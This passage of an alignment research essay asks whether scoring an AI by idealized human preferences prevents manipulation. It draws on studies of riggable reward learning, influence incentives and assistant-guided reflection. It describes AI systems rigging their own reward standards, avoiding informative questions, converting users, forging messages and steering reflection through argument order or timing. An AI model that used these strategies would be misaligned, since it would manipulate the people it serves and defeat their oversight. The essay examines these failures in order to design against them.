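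Armstrong encountered a version of this problem in 2015. In his example, borrowed from a comedy sketch, an AI is equally unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people. One is easy and the other hard, and the AI will learn which before it acts. It can produce three cakes or deaths if they are the easy option, but only one if they are the hard option. If it remains undecided about ethics, it will do the easy thing and expect 1.5 points. If it asks for guidance, a reliable source will tell it that the hard thing is right, and it will get 1 point. Asking doesn't make cake more likely than death to be right, so it satisfies the simple rule about expectations, but the AI still avoids asking. Armstrong therefore strengthened the rule to require that the AI's actions not shift its expected values even on the assumption that some further fact is true, such as that death is the easy option.

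A designer who wants to put a standard beyond an AI's reach should therefore aim for an uninfluenceable one.

### The envelope

It is possible to make any learning process uninfluenceable, including a riggable one. Armstrong and colleagues explain the method with three instructions to a new AI about an envelope:

- Maximize the reward function that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago.
- Maximize the reward function that will be in this envelope in an hour's time.
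- Maximize the reward function that would have been in this envelope in an hour's time if nobody had switched you on.

If an AI properly follows an instruction to use what an envelope contained an hour ago as its standard, it cannot change that standard, because the writing is in the past. If its standard is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. If its standard is what the envelope would contain in an hour without its interference, it again cannot change the standard, even though this one also concerns the future. The AI can still put a message in the envelope, but that does not change what would have been there otherwise.

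The general method is to choose a fixed *default policy*, π₀, and ask what the original learning process would have concluded if the AI had followed it:

η(*R* | *w*) = Σ P(*h* | *w*, π₀) × ρ(*R* | *h*), summed over every complete history *h*.

For each possible world, we work out which histories would have followed from the default policy, and which reward function the learning process would have produced after each. The AI's actual choices aren't part of this calculation, so they can't affect the result. Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to their rocks and diamonds example. If the default policy is to walk to the user and stay there, the agent can predict that the user would have corrected its settings to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. "When the reflection is only hypothetical" discusses the harder question of how to build a counterfactual judge for a real system.

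Armstrong and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of the career example. The agent moves around a four-by-three grid, with money one step north of its starting square and a stethoscope one step south. The father stands one step west of the start and the mother two steps east. The banker function gives 10 points for collecting the money, the doctor function gives 1 point for collecting the stethoscope, and each move subtracts 0.1. The agent adopts the answer of the first parent it meets. If it asks neither parent, it gives the two functions equal weight.

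The researchers compared this standard agent with a counterfactual one whose default policy was to walk east to the mother. The counterfactual agent's reward function was therefore whatever the mother would have said, and the researchers treated this as correct when calculating true scores. They trained each kind of agent 1,000 times in each setting, using a common trial-and-error learning method.

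| What the agent knows at the start | What the standard agent learns to do | Its score by its own reckoning | Its true score | Score of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
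| They agree, but not on what | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother will say banker, the standard agent already knows her answer, but the answer doesn't count until the agent goes and hears it. It therefore makes five moves when one would be enough, and scores 9.5 instead of 9.9. When both parents will say doctor, hearing them would leave the agent with a career worth at most 1 point. So it asks nobody, which keeps half its weight on banking, and takes the money. It scores itself at half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move, which is 4.9. By the correct standard the money is worth nothing, so its true score is −0.1 for the move.

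When the agent has no idea what either parent will say, it asks the father because he is nearer. By its own scoring, this earns 5.2 on average. But half the time the parents disagree, and the agent then collects the wrong item and scores −0.3, so its true average is 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother and gets 5.0.

In two of the four settings, the standard agent's reported score is higher than the counterfactual agent's, but its true score is lower. An overseer who compared the agents by reported score would choose the wrong one.

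However, what counts as "true" depends on the default policy the researchers chose. Their policy leads to the mother, and if they had chosen one that leads to the father, his answers would have been correct. The counterfactual method stops the agent from choosing between the parents, but it leaves that choice to whoever sets the default policy.

### Whether idealization makes the difference

These results depend on whether the AI's actions can change the reward function, not on what kind of preferences it records. Those preferences could be what Bob wants this minute or what he would want after ten years of careful thought. Designers therefore face two separate choices: whether to use current or idealized preferences, and whether to take them from a person the AI can affect.

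Suppose the system shows Bob conspiracy material ten times, and that he either hates each showing at −100 or loves it at +100. Suppose also that reflection with full information leaves his taste as it was, whichever taste he starts with. The four possible standards then give these scores:

| | From a person the AI cannot affect | From a person the AI can affect |
|---|---|---|
| **Current preferences** | What the original Bob wanted before he met the system: −1,000 | What Bob wants at the end: +1,000 |
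| **Idealized preferences** | What the original Bob would want after good reflection: −1,000 | What the Bob of the end would want after good reflection: +1,000 |

Leaving Bob alone scores zero in every cell. The AI does best to leave him alone under both standards in the left-hand column, where it cannot affect the Bob whose preferences it is judged by, and to convert him under both in the right-hand column, where it can. Switching from current to idealized preferences changes nothing in this example. Self-ratification is impossible in the left-hand column with either kind of preference.

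Kanwal and Tran's plan for governing an AI's influence on people includes a test of "reflective endorsement" that comes close to the bottom right-hand cell. It measures how much the person, judging the whole course of events by the preferences they have at the end, would have preferred some readily available alternative. A policy is acceptable if this dissatisfaction stays below a set limit. Since the AI has helped to form those final preferences, it could pass by producing a person who is content with what happened. Protection against this would have to come from the plan's other requirements, which include bounds on manipulation.

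Idealization helps a little in the right-hand column, because lies no longer work and the AI has to change Bob in ways that survive reflection. But it would be enough by itself only if reflection led to the same conclusion whatever state the AI had left him in, and the original Bob and the believer may well still disagree after reflecting.

Making the reflection more careful does not remove the incentive to manipulate either. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death and can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. The AI could work out which guard is honest and, once sure, take that guard's answer as final. But if it is nearly sure that the honest guard will say "cake", and death is easier to supply, it does better by never becoming quite sure, or by forcing the guard to answer "death" before it becomes sure. Asking a random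 guard immediately and accepting the answer is a proper learning process, although the AI will follow the liar half the time. An AI that helps Bob reflect until he is certain, and only then treats his view as binding, has the same problem as the AI that tries to identify the honest guard, because it can gain by influencing when Bob becomes certain and what he becomes certain of.

Designers can prevent an AI from changing the standard by using a record of the person's preferences from before the AI's influence began, though updating the record every month would let that influence back in. They can also ask what the person would have wanted if the AI had never run, and Carroll and colleagues include a standard of this kind in their comparison. This standard allows for changes of mind that would have happened anyway, so it does not hold people forever to what they thought at 25. But it gives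 the AI no credit for improvements that would not have happened without it, and if the person would have drifted into a bad state anyway, the standard will be bad too.

Some critics doubt that an early record contains enough to idealize. In the discussion of *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, an early definition of the idea, one commenter argues that people's preferences about the long-term future probably don't exist yet in enough detail to act on, and that only reflection could produce them. Another replies that they exist implicitly in how a person's brain works, since otherwise it is unclear why the person should care what the reflection produces.

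A standard can be uninfluenceable even if Bob has no finished set of preferences in his head. There only has to be a fact about what a given procedure would produce from him, much as there is a fact about the result of a long calculation before anyone has done it. If the procedure involves chance, the fact is a set of probabilities, which the definition of η allows. The doubt that Bob has finished preferences is a stronger objection to the view that the result of reflection has authority because he already held those values.

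### Three conditions for making self-ratification impossible

Self-ratification is impossible if the AI cannot affect any input to the standard, the designers fix one idealization procedure in advance, and the AI's score depends on the standard itself rather than on an estimate the AI can affect.

The standard can be written as *S* = *f*(*x*), where *f* is the idealization procedure and *x* is everything it starts from. If the AI cannot change *f* or *x*, it cannot change *S*. Two courses of action can then receive different scores only because *S* rates them differently, not because one of them changed *S*. This follows almost directly from the definitions, so any real dispute will be about whether an actual system meets the conditions.

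The AI must be unable to influence any of the procedure's inputs, not just the starting point. For example, if the procedure informs Bob from an encyclopedia, the AI must be unable to edit it, and if Bob argues with critics, the AI must be unable to win them over first. Armstrong lists ways in which an AI that learns by asking questions could get the answers it wants. It could choose which people to ask which questions, ask when they are tired, and use leading questions or deliberately ambiguous wording. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten someone, or take over the communication channel and answer the questions itself. Designers could meet this condition by fixing all the inputs at an early date, or by asking what the inputs would have been without the AI. Either way, they have to include everything the procedure uses.

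The designers need to fix one procedure because *f* can change the result as much as *x* can. If they leave open how long Bob should reflect, or whether he should first experience being a believer, someone must decide later, and an AI can influence the standard by influencing that person. The section "When several idealizations are equally defensible" covers the consequences.

The condition about estimates is easy to miss because nobody can observe idealized preferences directly. In the envelope example, the AI cannot change what someone wrote an hour ago. But if an evaluator scores the AI by opening the envelope and reading the paper inside, the AI can improve its score by swapping the paper, even though the standard stays the same. Similarly, a panel that estimates what the original Bob would have wanted can be mistaken, and an AI may be able to encourage the mistake. The section "Checking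 an AI against preferences nobody can observe" discusses this problem.

Everitt and colleagues analyse a different design, in which the AI aims directly at what the user really wants and forms its own estimate of that, treating whatever the user tells it as evidence. Under their assumptions, its only motive to influence that evidence is to make it more informative, though this could include questioning people more forcefully than they would like. It has no motive to fool itself, because a false belief about what the user wants would only make it worse at achieving it.

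The weak point of this design is the link between what users say and what they want. The AI never sees the true reward function, so it can't learn this link from experience, and the designers have to supply it. One suggestion is to assume that users pursue their goals more or less rationally. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for evidence that the AI has tampered with. If Bob now asks for conspiracy videos because the system has manipulated him, an AI that assumes his requests are rational will wrongly conclude that he always wanted them.

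### The cost of leaving no room for correction

Making a learning process uninfluenceable has a serious practical drawback, because its designers must settle a great deal beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process that people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable", since the AI's behaviour can affect whether they intervene and what they change. But even an instruction as simple as "ask a parent" needs definitions of "ask" and "parent" that a machine can apply correctly in situations nobody foresaw. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and correct.

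The drawback is larger for idealized preferences than for a written instruction, because the designers have more to get wrong. Suppose they realize after a year that their procedure should have discounted the influence of Bob's persistent uncle. They can't correct the mistake if they have made the procedure unchangeable. But if they can change it, they will be doing so after a year of working with the AI, which may have helped convince them that the uncle was the problem.

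Everitt and colleagues propose a design that leaves users some room to correct the AI. The AI learns in an uninfluenceable way, but it plans each action as if its current learning process will never change. If the learning goes wrong, the users can replace it with a simpler arrangement in which they set the reward function directly. Because the AI ignores this possibility when it plans, it has no motive to prevent the replacement or to bring it about, provided that the learning process affects the world only through the AI's actions and that the reward depends only on the state of the world. The users' decision may still reflect what the AI has already told them, because the AI can influence people without having a motive to. And because the AI does not plan for a change of standard, it may by then have done things that make the new standard impossible to meet.

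## What an AI may still do to people under a fixed idealized standard

Suppose designers have met the three conditions that make self-ratification impossible, so nothing the AI does can alter the idealized preferences that determine its score. The AI can still change people, and it may have reason to. Its score depends on what happens to Bob, which depends partly on what he believes, wants and fears. If changing Bob makes the highest-scoring course of events easier to reach, the AI does best to change him.

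Deception is the simplest case. Carroll and colleagues mention that designers could score events as the person would if their beliefs were correct, so that the AI gains nothing by fooling the person about what happened. But the AI could still lie to bring about an event that scores well. If an informed Bob would want the actual Bob to see a doctor, a false story about a neighbour's sudden death might get him there sooner than the truth would.

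### A model in which the person can change

The formal model behind the Bob example keeps the person apart from the preferences that do the scoring. It extends the *Markov decision process*, the usual mathematical description of a system that acts step by step. Carroll and colleagues call their version a dynamic-reward Markov decision process and give it five parts, ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*θ⟩:

- *S* is the set of possible states of the outside world.
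- Θ is the set of the person's possible *cognitive states*. A cognitive state θ includes everything about the person that affects how they would score what the AI does, such as their preferences, beliefs and mood.
- *A* is the set of actions open to the AI.
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the probability that action *a* moves the world from *s* to *s*′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the score that the person would give to that step in the world if they were in state θ.

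A person in any cognitive state can score any step, including one that happens while they are in a different state. The original Bob can therefore score a step in which conspiracy material is shown to the believer he might become. The model leaves open whose scores count, so designers have to add an *objective*, a rule that gives one number to each complete course of events.

To say that an AI influenced someone, we need something to compare with. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing at every step. A policy π influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states they pass through over *H* steps:

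P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | inaction).

An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person.

This definition is broader than Everitt and colleagues' test for a motive, because it also covers side effects. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system rewarded only for acting at random. Changing people would not increase its reward, but if its random behaviour happens to change them, the objective creates an influence incentive.

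The comparison with inaction is harder to apply to a real product such as a news feed, which has to show something. Carroll and colleagues count ordinary news as inaction in their clickbait example, but concede that this is somewhat arbitrary.

### Derek becomes a poet

In this model, judging an AI by idealized preferences means choosing one cognitive state, θ\*, and adding up the scores that the person would give in that state:

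*R*θ\*(*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁) + *R*θ\*(*s*₁, *a*₁, *s*₂) + … , over all *H* steps.

Carroll and colleagues call this objective *privileged reward*, and they give Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as an example. The person never has to be in state θ\*, and in most idealizations nobody could be. The researchers don't object to the objective if designers pick a θ\* that leads to good behaviour. But they show that it can still reward an AI for changing people, and even for moving someone away from θ\*.

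In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he never pursues this ambition. An AI assistant could motivate him to pursue it, but he will hate living as a poet.

Suppose the standard is the preferences of the ambitious Derek, who favours poetry at every step. The AI's best policy is then to get Derek writing and keep him writing. Once he is a poet, Derek scores each step at −10, so his total is −100 after ten steps and −1,000 after a hundred, while the AI's score keeps rising. The AI has turned him into someone who no longer shares the ambition, and it has no reason to stop when he objects. Carroll and colleagues point out that similar examples can be made arbitrarily bad, because nothing in the standard limits how unhappy the later Derek may be.

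This isn't self-ratification, because the unhappy Derek condemns what the AI has done. The AI also gains nothing from his change of heart, which is a by-product of giving the ambitious Derek what he wanted.

More information need not change Derek's mind about poetry. A defender of idealization might argue that the ambitious Derek is the wrong choice of θ\*, because a fully informed Derek would know how miserable the life would make him. That would help if his ambition rested on a mistake, but he already accepts that poetry may not make him happy. People can knowingly choose a demanding career or a difficult cause on those terms.

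In another of the paper's examples, which the researchers admit is implausible, the AI deliberately changes the person. A man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, since he always falls one unit short of his target. The AI can leave him alone or make him anxious about dehydration, which raises his target to three or four.

One unit a day scores −1 under the man's original preferences, and two units score 0. The AI therefore does best by frightening him into aiming for three, because he will then drink two. Those two units score −5 under his new preferences, which also count the distress of worrying, so he is worse off by his own account even though he is drinking exactly what he originally wanted.

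The standard doesn't count the worry as a harm because reward functions in this model score the state of the world and the AI's actions, and can't directly score a change from one cognitive state to another. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest letting reward functions score such changes. Bob is protected because his original self objects to being shown the material, whereas the drinker's original preferences concern only water.

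Both cases are invented, so they prove that a fixed standard can reward harmful influence but not that it often would.

### How the rival objectives compare

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including privileged reward. The table shows the best policy under each objective for Bob before his conversion, for Derek, and for a reader who trusts a news feed until clickbait disillusions him. The privileged reward row uses the preferences of the original Bob, the ambitious Derek and the trusting reader.

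| How the AI is scored | Bob | Derek | The reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| By preferences of the moment | Convert him | Leave him alone | Ordinary news, then clickbait at the last step |
| By final preferences | Convert him | Keep him writing until the last step, then stop | Ordinary news |
| By initial preferences | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait |
| By the preferences he would have had without the AI | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait |
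| By preferences of the moment, with all influence banned | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Ordinary news |
| By preferences of the moment, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait while he still trusts the feed |
| By one privileged set of preferences | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait |
| Only acting where every reachable version of him prefers the result to inaction | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Ordinary news |

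Idealization would improve the privileged row for the reader, but not necessarily for Derek. A reader who knew a headline was misleading would have no reason to score it highly.

**Preferences of the moment.** Bob's conversion is an instance of a general result, which Carroll and colleagues prove for simple cases with no element of chance, where the person can change only once and never change back. If the changed person would give a higher average score per step than the unchanged person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to influence the person. It may do so even when the person prefers to be left alone in both cognitive states. In one example, he prefers this by 5 to 0 in the first state and by 25 to 20 in the second. The AI still influences him at every step but the last, because influence keeps him in the second state, where even the worse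 option scores 20.

Derek's case shows how an AI could exploit being judged in hindsight by a person's final preferences. The AI keeps him writing until the last step and then lets him stop. His ambition then returns, and he approves of the years he spent hating poetry.

**Looking one step ahead.** A short horizon protects Bob but not Derek or the reader, and it makes the system less capable. It can also be hard to tell whether a system really has a short horizon. Suppose a video site picks each video by its predicted effect on how long the user will stay, and engineers keep retraining the predictor on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, this process arrives at the same policy as deliberate long-term planning.

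Judging an AI by a person's initial preferences protects the person as he was at the start, but it also entrenches whatever preferences he had then and can keep people from discovering new tastes. In an example based on a cooking video game, a human player likes delivering finished plates and doesn't care about handling onions, but doing either task makes him like it more. Putting a single onion in a pot would move him halfway from caring only about plates to caring only about onions. A robot partner that maximizes his initial preferences has an incentive to block his way to the onions, even when using one would raise the score in the game.

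Judging the AI by the preferences people would have developed without it avoids that kind of entrenchment but doesn't help Derek. Because he never becomes a poet without the AI, he never loses his ambition, and the standard still favours poetry.

Carroll and colleagues put the *path-specific objectives* of Farquhar and colleagues (2022) in the same group. With these objectives, designers mark some part of the world, such as a person's preferences, as something the AI must not use as a means, and reward the AI only for effects that don't pass through that part. On a causal graph, they leave out the paths that lead from the AI's action through the person's preferences to the score.

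An AI trained this way has no incentive to change someone's preferences in order to score better, but it may still change them by accident. The approach therefore relies on accidental effects being fairly harmless, a property Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. Carroll and colleagues point out that many real settings seem to lack it, as did a simulated recommender system in Farquhar's paper.

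How much a path-specific objective prevents depends on which paths the designers leave out. If they only stop the drinker's new preferences from affecting how events are scored, the AI still scores highest by frightening him, because his original preferences favour two units over one. If they also leave out effects that pass through his preferences to his behaviour, the AI gets no credit for frightening him, since fear makes him drink more only by changing his aims. But then a personal trainer also gets no credit for making Diana want to exercise, nor does a tutor for making a pupil curious. Neither version protects Derek if the AI can get him writing without first changing what he wants, because his misery is only a side effect.

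Designers could instead ban influence by requiring the AI to leave the probabilities of the person's cognitive states exactly as they would have been if it had done nothing. This protects Bob, Derek and the drinker. It also stops the trainer from nudging Diana, and in most of the paper's examples the only policy this allows is to do nothing. A social media feed could hardly comply, since whatever it shows will influence its users.

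Kanwal and Tran propose limiting an AI's influence on a person's preferences rather than banning it. They measure the distance between the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy and under a baseline policy. This distance must stay below a maximum at each step, and its sum over all steps must stay within a budget. The baseline could be inaction or, for an educational system, a human tutor. These limits leave room for teaching, but someone has to choose the baseline and the size of the budget.

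The measure can also miss changes in a person's preferences because it compares averages. If a system were equally likely to push a person towards either of two opposite extremes, the expected preference could stay the same, and the system would use none of its budget.

**Agreement among all versions of the person.** The most cautious objective allows a policy only if the person would score it at least as highly as inaction in every cognitive state they could reach. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues call this *ParetoUD* (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"). It doesn't require comparing one version's scores with another's.

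Some influence passes this test. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the Taylor who becomes a cook and the Taylor who becomes a teacher all agree that staying undecided would be worst, so the AI may encourage either career. But the original Bob would veto his conversion, the tired Diana would veto the trainer's nudges, and the unhappy Derek would veto becoming a poet.

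Kanwal and Tran object that in real settings the rule would probably recommend inaction most of the time. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is very conservative, and suggest that if no action would be unambiguously good, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

ParetoUD also permits the AI to frighten the drinker, which is a less obvious flaw. Every version of him prefers two units of water to one. The harm from worrying depends on which version evaluates the outcome, not on how much he drinks, so it cancels out when one unit is compared with two. Requiring unanimity therefore can't protect him from a change that can't be evaluated under any of his preferences.

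Designers could combine this rule with idealization. The preferences that must agree can include some that the person could never reach, so an idealized Bob could have a veto alongside the actual Bobs instead of deciding alone. This would stop the AI from imposing the idealized Bob's judgment on a Bob who rejects it. But if Bob were already a believer, his present self could veto any attempt to change his mind.

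### Would an idealized Bob approve of manipulation?

A wise and well-informed Bob might want an AI to manipulate his less wise actual self. The natural defence of the idealized standard, that such a Bob would not want an AI to manipulate him, may therefore fail to protect the actual Bob.

Suppose Bob already believes the theories when the AI meets him, and that on reflection he would want to be free of them. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that each month of belief scores −100 under his idealized preferences. Honest conversation would take six months to change his mind, for a total of −600. A forged message in which his new friends mock him would change it in a day. The AI does better by forging the message unless the idealized Bob scores the forgery itself below −600. If honest conversation would take a year, that threshold would be −1,200.

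There is reason to expect a person's idealized self to be lenient, since he knows how things turn out and isn't the one who will feel humiliated. People also distrust paternalism partly because, as Yudkowsky said of human friends, the person who interferes may be wrong about what is good for them. This reason is weaker if an AI can predict idealized preferences accurately.

Diana's case is a milder version of the problem. Carroll and colleagues say someone might side with the trainer by arguing that the energized Diana better represents her "higher self", and they compare this reasoning to Yudkowsky's. They warn that it could be paternalistic, because the tired Diana may be right that she doesn't want to be bothered.

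Defenders can reply that many people object to manipulation in itself. Someone tricked into a good decision can resent the trick, and may still resent it after learning more about how good the decision was. If that attitude survives reflection, it is part of the person's idealized preferences and counts against sending the forged message.

This reply works only if the standard scores how a person changes as well as where they end up. The drinker's preferences do not meet this condition. Designers would have to ask the idealized person about the AI's methods and record the answers in a form the scoring can use. The idealized Bob would also have to extend his objection to what happens to his actual self. He may be more likely to do so if the procedure has him vividly imagine being deceived than if it only tells him the results.

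The idealized Bob must also object strongly enough to rule manipulation out. If he treats it as one harm among others, a large enough benefit will outweigh it, as in the example of the forged message. His objection holds at any stakes only if he treats manipulation as forbidden, and some thoughtful people would not. A man who has watched a brother die of an addiction might sincerely want someone to trick him out of his own if he ever developed one.

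Designers who don't want to depend on Bob's view can add separate limits on the AI's methods. Kanwal and Tran propose a rule that factual errors in the beliefs shaping a person's preferences must not be expected to grow. This would probably forbid the forged message, because it would make Bob believe something false about his friends. It would also forbid frightening the drinker with false claims, though perhaps not with a one-sided selection of true ones. But if the idealized Bob would have welcomed the forgery, the rule overrides his idealized preferences, so designers need another justification for it.

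Philosophers have proposed similar tests for *nudges*, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. According to Carroll and colleagues, Paul and Sunstein (2019) consider a nudge legitimate if it leaves the person better off by their own later judgment. Pettigrew (2022) objects that the nudge may have manipulated that judgment, and suggests that people should agree both before and after the nudge that it is beneficial.

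Pettigrew's test would rule out the forged message, since Bob the believer would refuse it. But if we ask Bob whether he wants to lose his beliefs, he will also refuse an honest attempt to rescue him from them. He may answer differently if we ask which methods he would accept. A convinced believer can agree to hear his critics out because he expects to win the argument, but he has no such reason to agree to a trick. Asking for consent to the method would let an AI argue with Bob but not deceive him. This approach would not help a believer who refuses to listen to anyone.

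### Values that develop only through living

People also change for the better, sometimes in ways they could not have worked out beforehand. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences can't be the target for an assistant with a broad role, because they change over time and vary with context. Kanwal and Tran extend this objection to standards based on reflection. Such standards may improve on what people say they want, but designers still treat them as fixed once specified.

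Suppose a woman of 25 cares mainly about her career. She takes up the cello with an AI tutor, and by 40 music matters more to her than anything else. Her idealized preferences at 25 might have given music only modest weight, because no amount of reflection could show her how fifteen years of playing would change her. Under a standard fixed at 25, the tutor would then get little credit for the part of her life she values most. That standard might even favour an assistant that had steered her back to her career.

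Defenders of idealization can answer that a fixed standard can allow a person's way of life to change. At 25, after reflection, she might want to be free to develop new interests later, and want the AI to respect them. The standard would then include a rule such as "if she comes to love something through her own practice and honest teaching, count that love".

Carroll and colleagues prove that any objective for a person with changing preferences can be written as a single fixed reward function, provided that the function can depend on everything that has happened so far. A fixed standard can therefore respond to a person's growth.

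But the same theorem applies to scoring the AI by Bob's preferences of the moment. That objective is also a fixed function of the whole history, and it still rewards the AI for converting him. If the rule in the cellist's standard deferred to whatever she came to want, her tutor could score well by giving her tastes that are easy to satisfy, and preferences the AI had shaped would again determine its score. The rule has to defer only to changes that came about in acceptable ways, and her reflection at 25 has to determine which ways those are.

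That is less than the critics ask for. At 25 she can approve of honest teaching without foreseeing where it will lead, much as people choose a university without knowing what they will believe when they leave. But her views about how people should change may also improve. If at 40 she thinks she used to be too suspicious of religious communities, for example, or too trusting of charismatic teachers, the standard will still apply the rule she held at 25. Letting her revise the rule would solve this, but it would also give the AI a reason to influence the revision.

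Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose judging a general assistant by the ideal of a good assistant rather than by a person's preferences. Everyone with a stake in the matter would negotiate what that ideal requires. The resulting norms could permit teaching and forbid manipulation without anyone first having to work out what a particular person would want after reflection. They need not prevent people from growing in unexpected ways, since a good teacher's duties don't depend on the pupil's tastes staying the same.

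The negotiators still have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. Kanwal and Tran concede that their own approach also requires such a decision, since a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing preferences involve addiction, violence or discrimination, and someone must then judge which changes are improvements. That judgment comes from the person's own reflection under an idealized standard, but partly from other people under negotiated norms. An AI that talks to all of them every day may influence what they agree on.

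## When people reflect with an AI's help

An obvious way to find out what Bob would want after good reflection is to let him reflect. Designers could give him a year free of other duties, with evidence to read, people to argue with, and an AI assistant that finds sources, explains them and points out gaps in his reasoning. The preferences he held at the end would be the standard. Nobody would have to predict his conclusions, and he could recognize them as his own.

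However, an assistant supplies many of the inputs to such a standard, so if the AI being judged is also Bob's assistant, it can rig the procedure. Giving Bob a different assistant removes that opportunity, but the standard still depends partly on an AI and on whoever built it.

### Where an assistant can affect the result

Bob might start the year rested and among friends, or frightened and exhausted with the assistant as his main company. If the assistant has already worked with him for months, it can affect which condition he starts in.

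Bob's beliefs about AI also affect how readily he argues back. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's first opinion. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people described an AI's opinions as fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change them. If Bob thinks of his assistant this way, he will probably test its arguments less than a friend's.

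The assistant can also affect which facts and experiences Bob encounters, because there are more relevant facts than he can read in a year. It could give him mostly documents about real government cover-ups or mostly memoirs by people who left conspiracy movements, and all of them could be true. It could suggest that he spend a weekend with fellow believers or with families that believers no longer speak to.

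An experiment by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, shows how much an honest assistant's preferences can matter. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data with an AI agent, making four analytical decisions along the way, and then recommend a policy. For each decision, and for the recommendation, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the specialists did not know its side had been assigned.

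The specialists followed the agent on 86 per cent of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The sides assigned on these decisions alone predicted 82 per cent of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. An assistant can therefore strongly influence a conclusion through the smaller decisions that come before it.

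More than half of the specialists rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's points and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Bob's feeling that he reached his conclusion himself is therefore weak evidence that he did. But these specialists were doing an assigned task in which either option was defensible, so they lost little by following the agent. People may defer less when they are deciding what to care about.

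The verdict can also depend on when Bob stops reflecting. Suppose his opinion is so unsettled that at the end of any month he is equally likely to be for or against seeing the conspiracy material, whatever he thought a month earlier. If the designers fix the end date, each verdict has an even chance. Now suppose that the assistant may suggest at the end of each of the first four months that he has thought enough, and that Bob always agrees. If it makes the suggestion the first time he favours seeing the material, he will finish in favour unless he is against it at the end of all four months, which has a 1 in 16 chance. The same method works for a verdict against, so the assistant can produce either verdict 15 times in 16 without giving him any arguments.

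### How the order of arguments can decide the outcome

Reflection is *path-dependent* if the order of its steps affects where it ends. Suppose Bob is undecided about the conspiracy material and will hear two arguments. One is that governments have concealed real crimes, so suspicion is sensible. The other is that the people who make the videos profit from frightening their viewers. Bob's view has a score, which is positive when he favours the material and negative when he opposes it. Each argument moves his score 2 points in its direction, or only 1 point if he already leans the other way.

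He might respond like this because once he distrusts governments, he will suspect that the attack on the film-makers is a smear, and once he distrusts the film-makers, he will suspect that they chose their examples of government crimes to suit themselves.

| Argument he hears first | After the first argument | After both arguments | After hearing both again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments have concealed crimes | +2 | +1 | +2 |
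| Film-makers profit from fear | −2 | −1 | −2 |

Both versions of Bob have heard the same arguments. When each reviews the arguments again, in either order, he moves further in the direction he already leans. Both results would satisfy a rule that Bob should stop once he has considered everything and his view has settled, so an assistant that chooses the order of the arguments in the first week determines which conclusion he reaches.

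Designers can't get rid of path dependence just by forbidding people to discount arguments. Bob would end at zero in either order if each argument always moved him 2 points, so a critic could call his discounting a bias that good reflection would remove. But it is often reasonable to interpret new claims in light of existing beliefs. A juror who has learned that a witness lies should discount the rest of his testimony, and no simple rule separates this from prejudice.

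Expertise doesn't seem to remove the effect of order on moral judgments either. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral puzzles in different orders. The puzzles included versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by causing one death. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's, and also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

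In a follow-up (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. This didn't reduce the effects. Nor were the effects smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had already held a stable opinion on it. These were brief judgments about hypothetical cases, and a year of discussion might reduce some of the differences. But the philosophers had already spent a long time reflecting on such questions in their training, and they still showed the effects.

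A long reflection also needs records. Bob may ask his assistant in June what he concluded in March, and research on *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for another, suggests that he could easily accept a false answer. Before the 2010 Swedish general election, Lars Hall and colleagues (2013) surveyed voters on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. They switched some of the answers by sleight of hand, so that the completed form put each voter in the opposite camp, and then asked the voters to explain those answers. The voters noticed at most 22 per cent of the switched answers, and 92 per cent of the voters accepted the false overall score as their own. Afterwards, 48 per cent were willing to consider voting for the other coalition.

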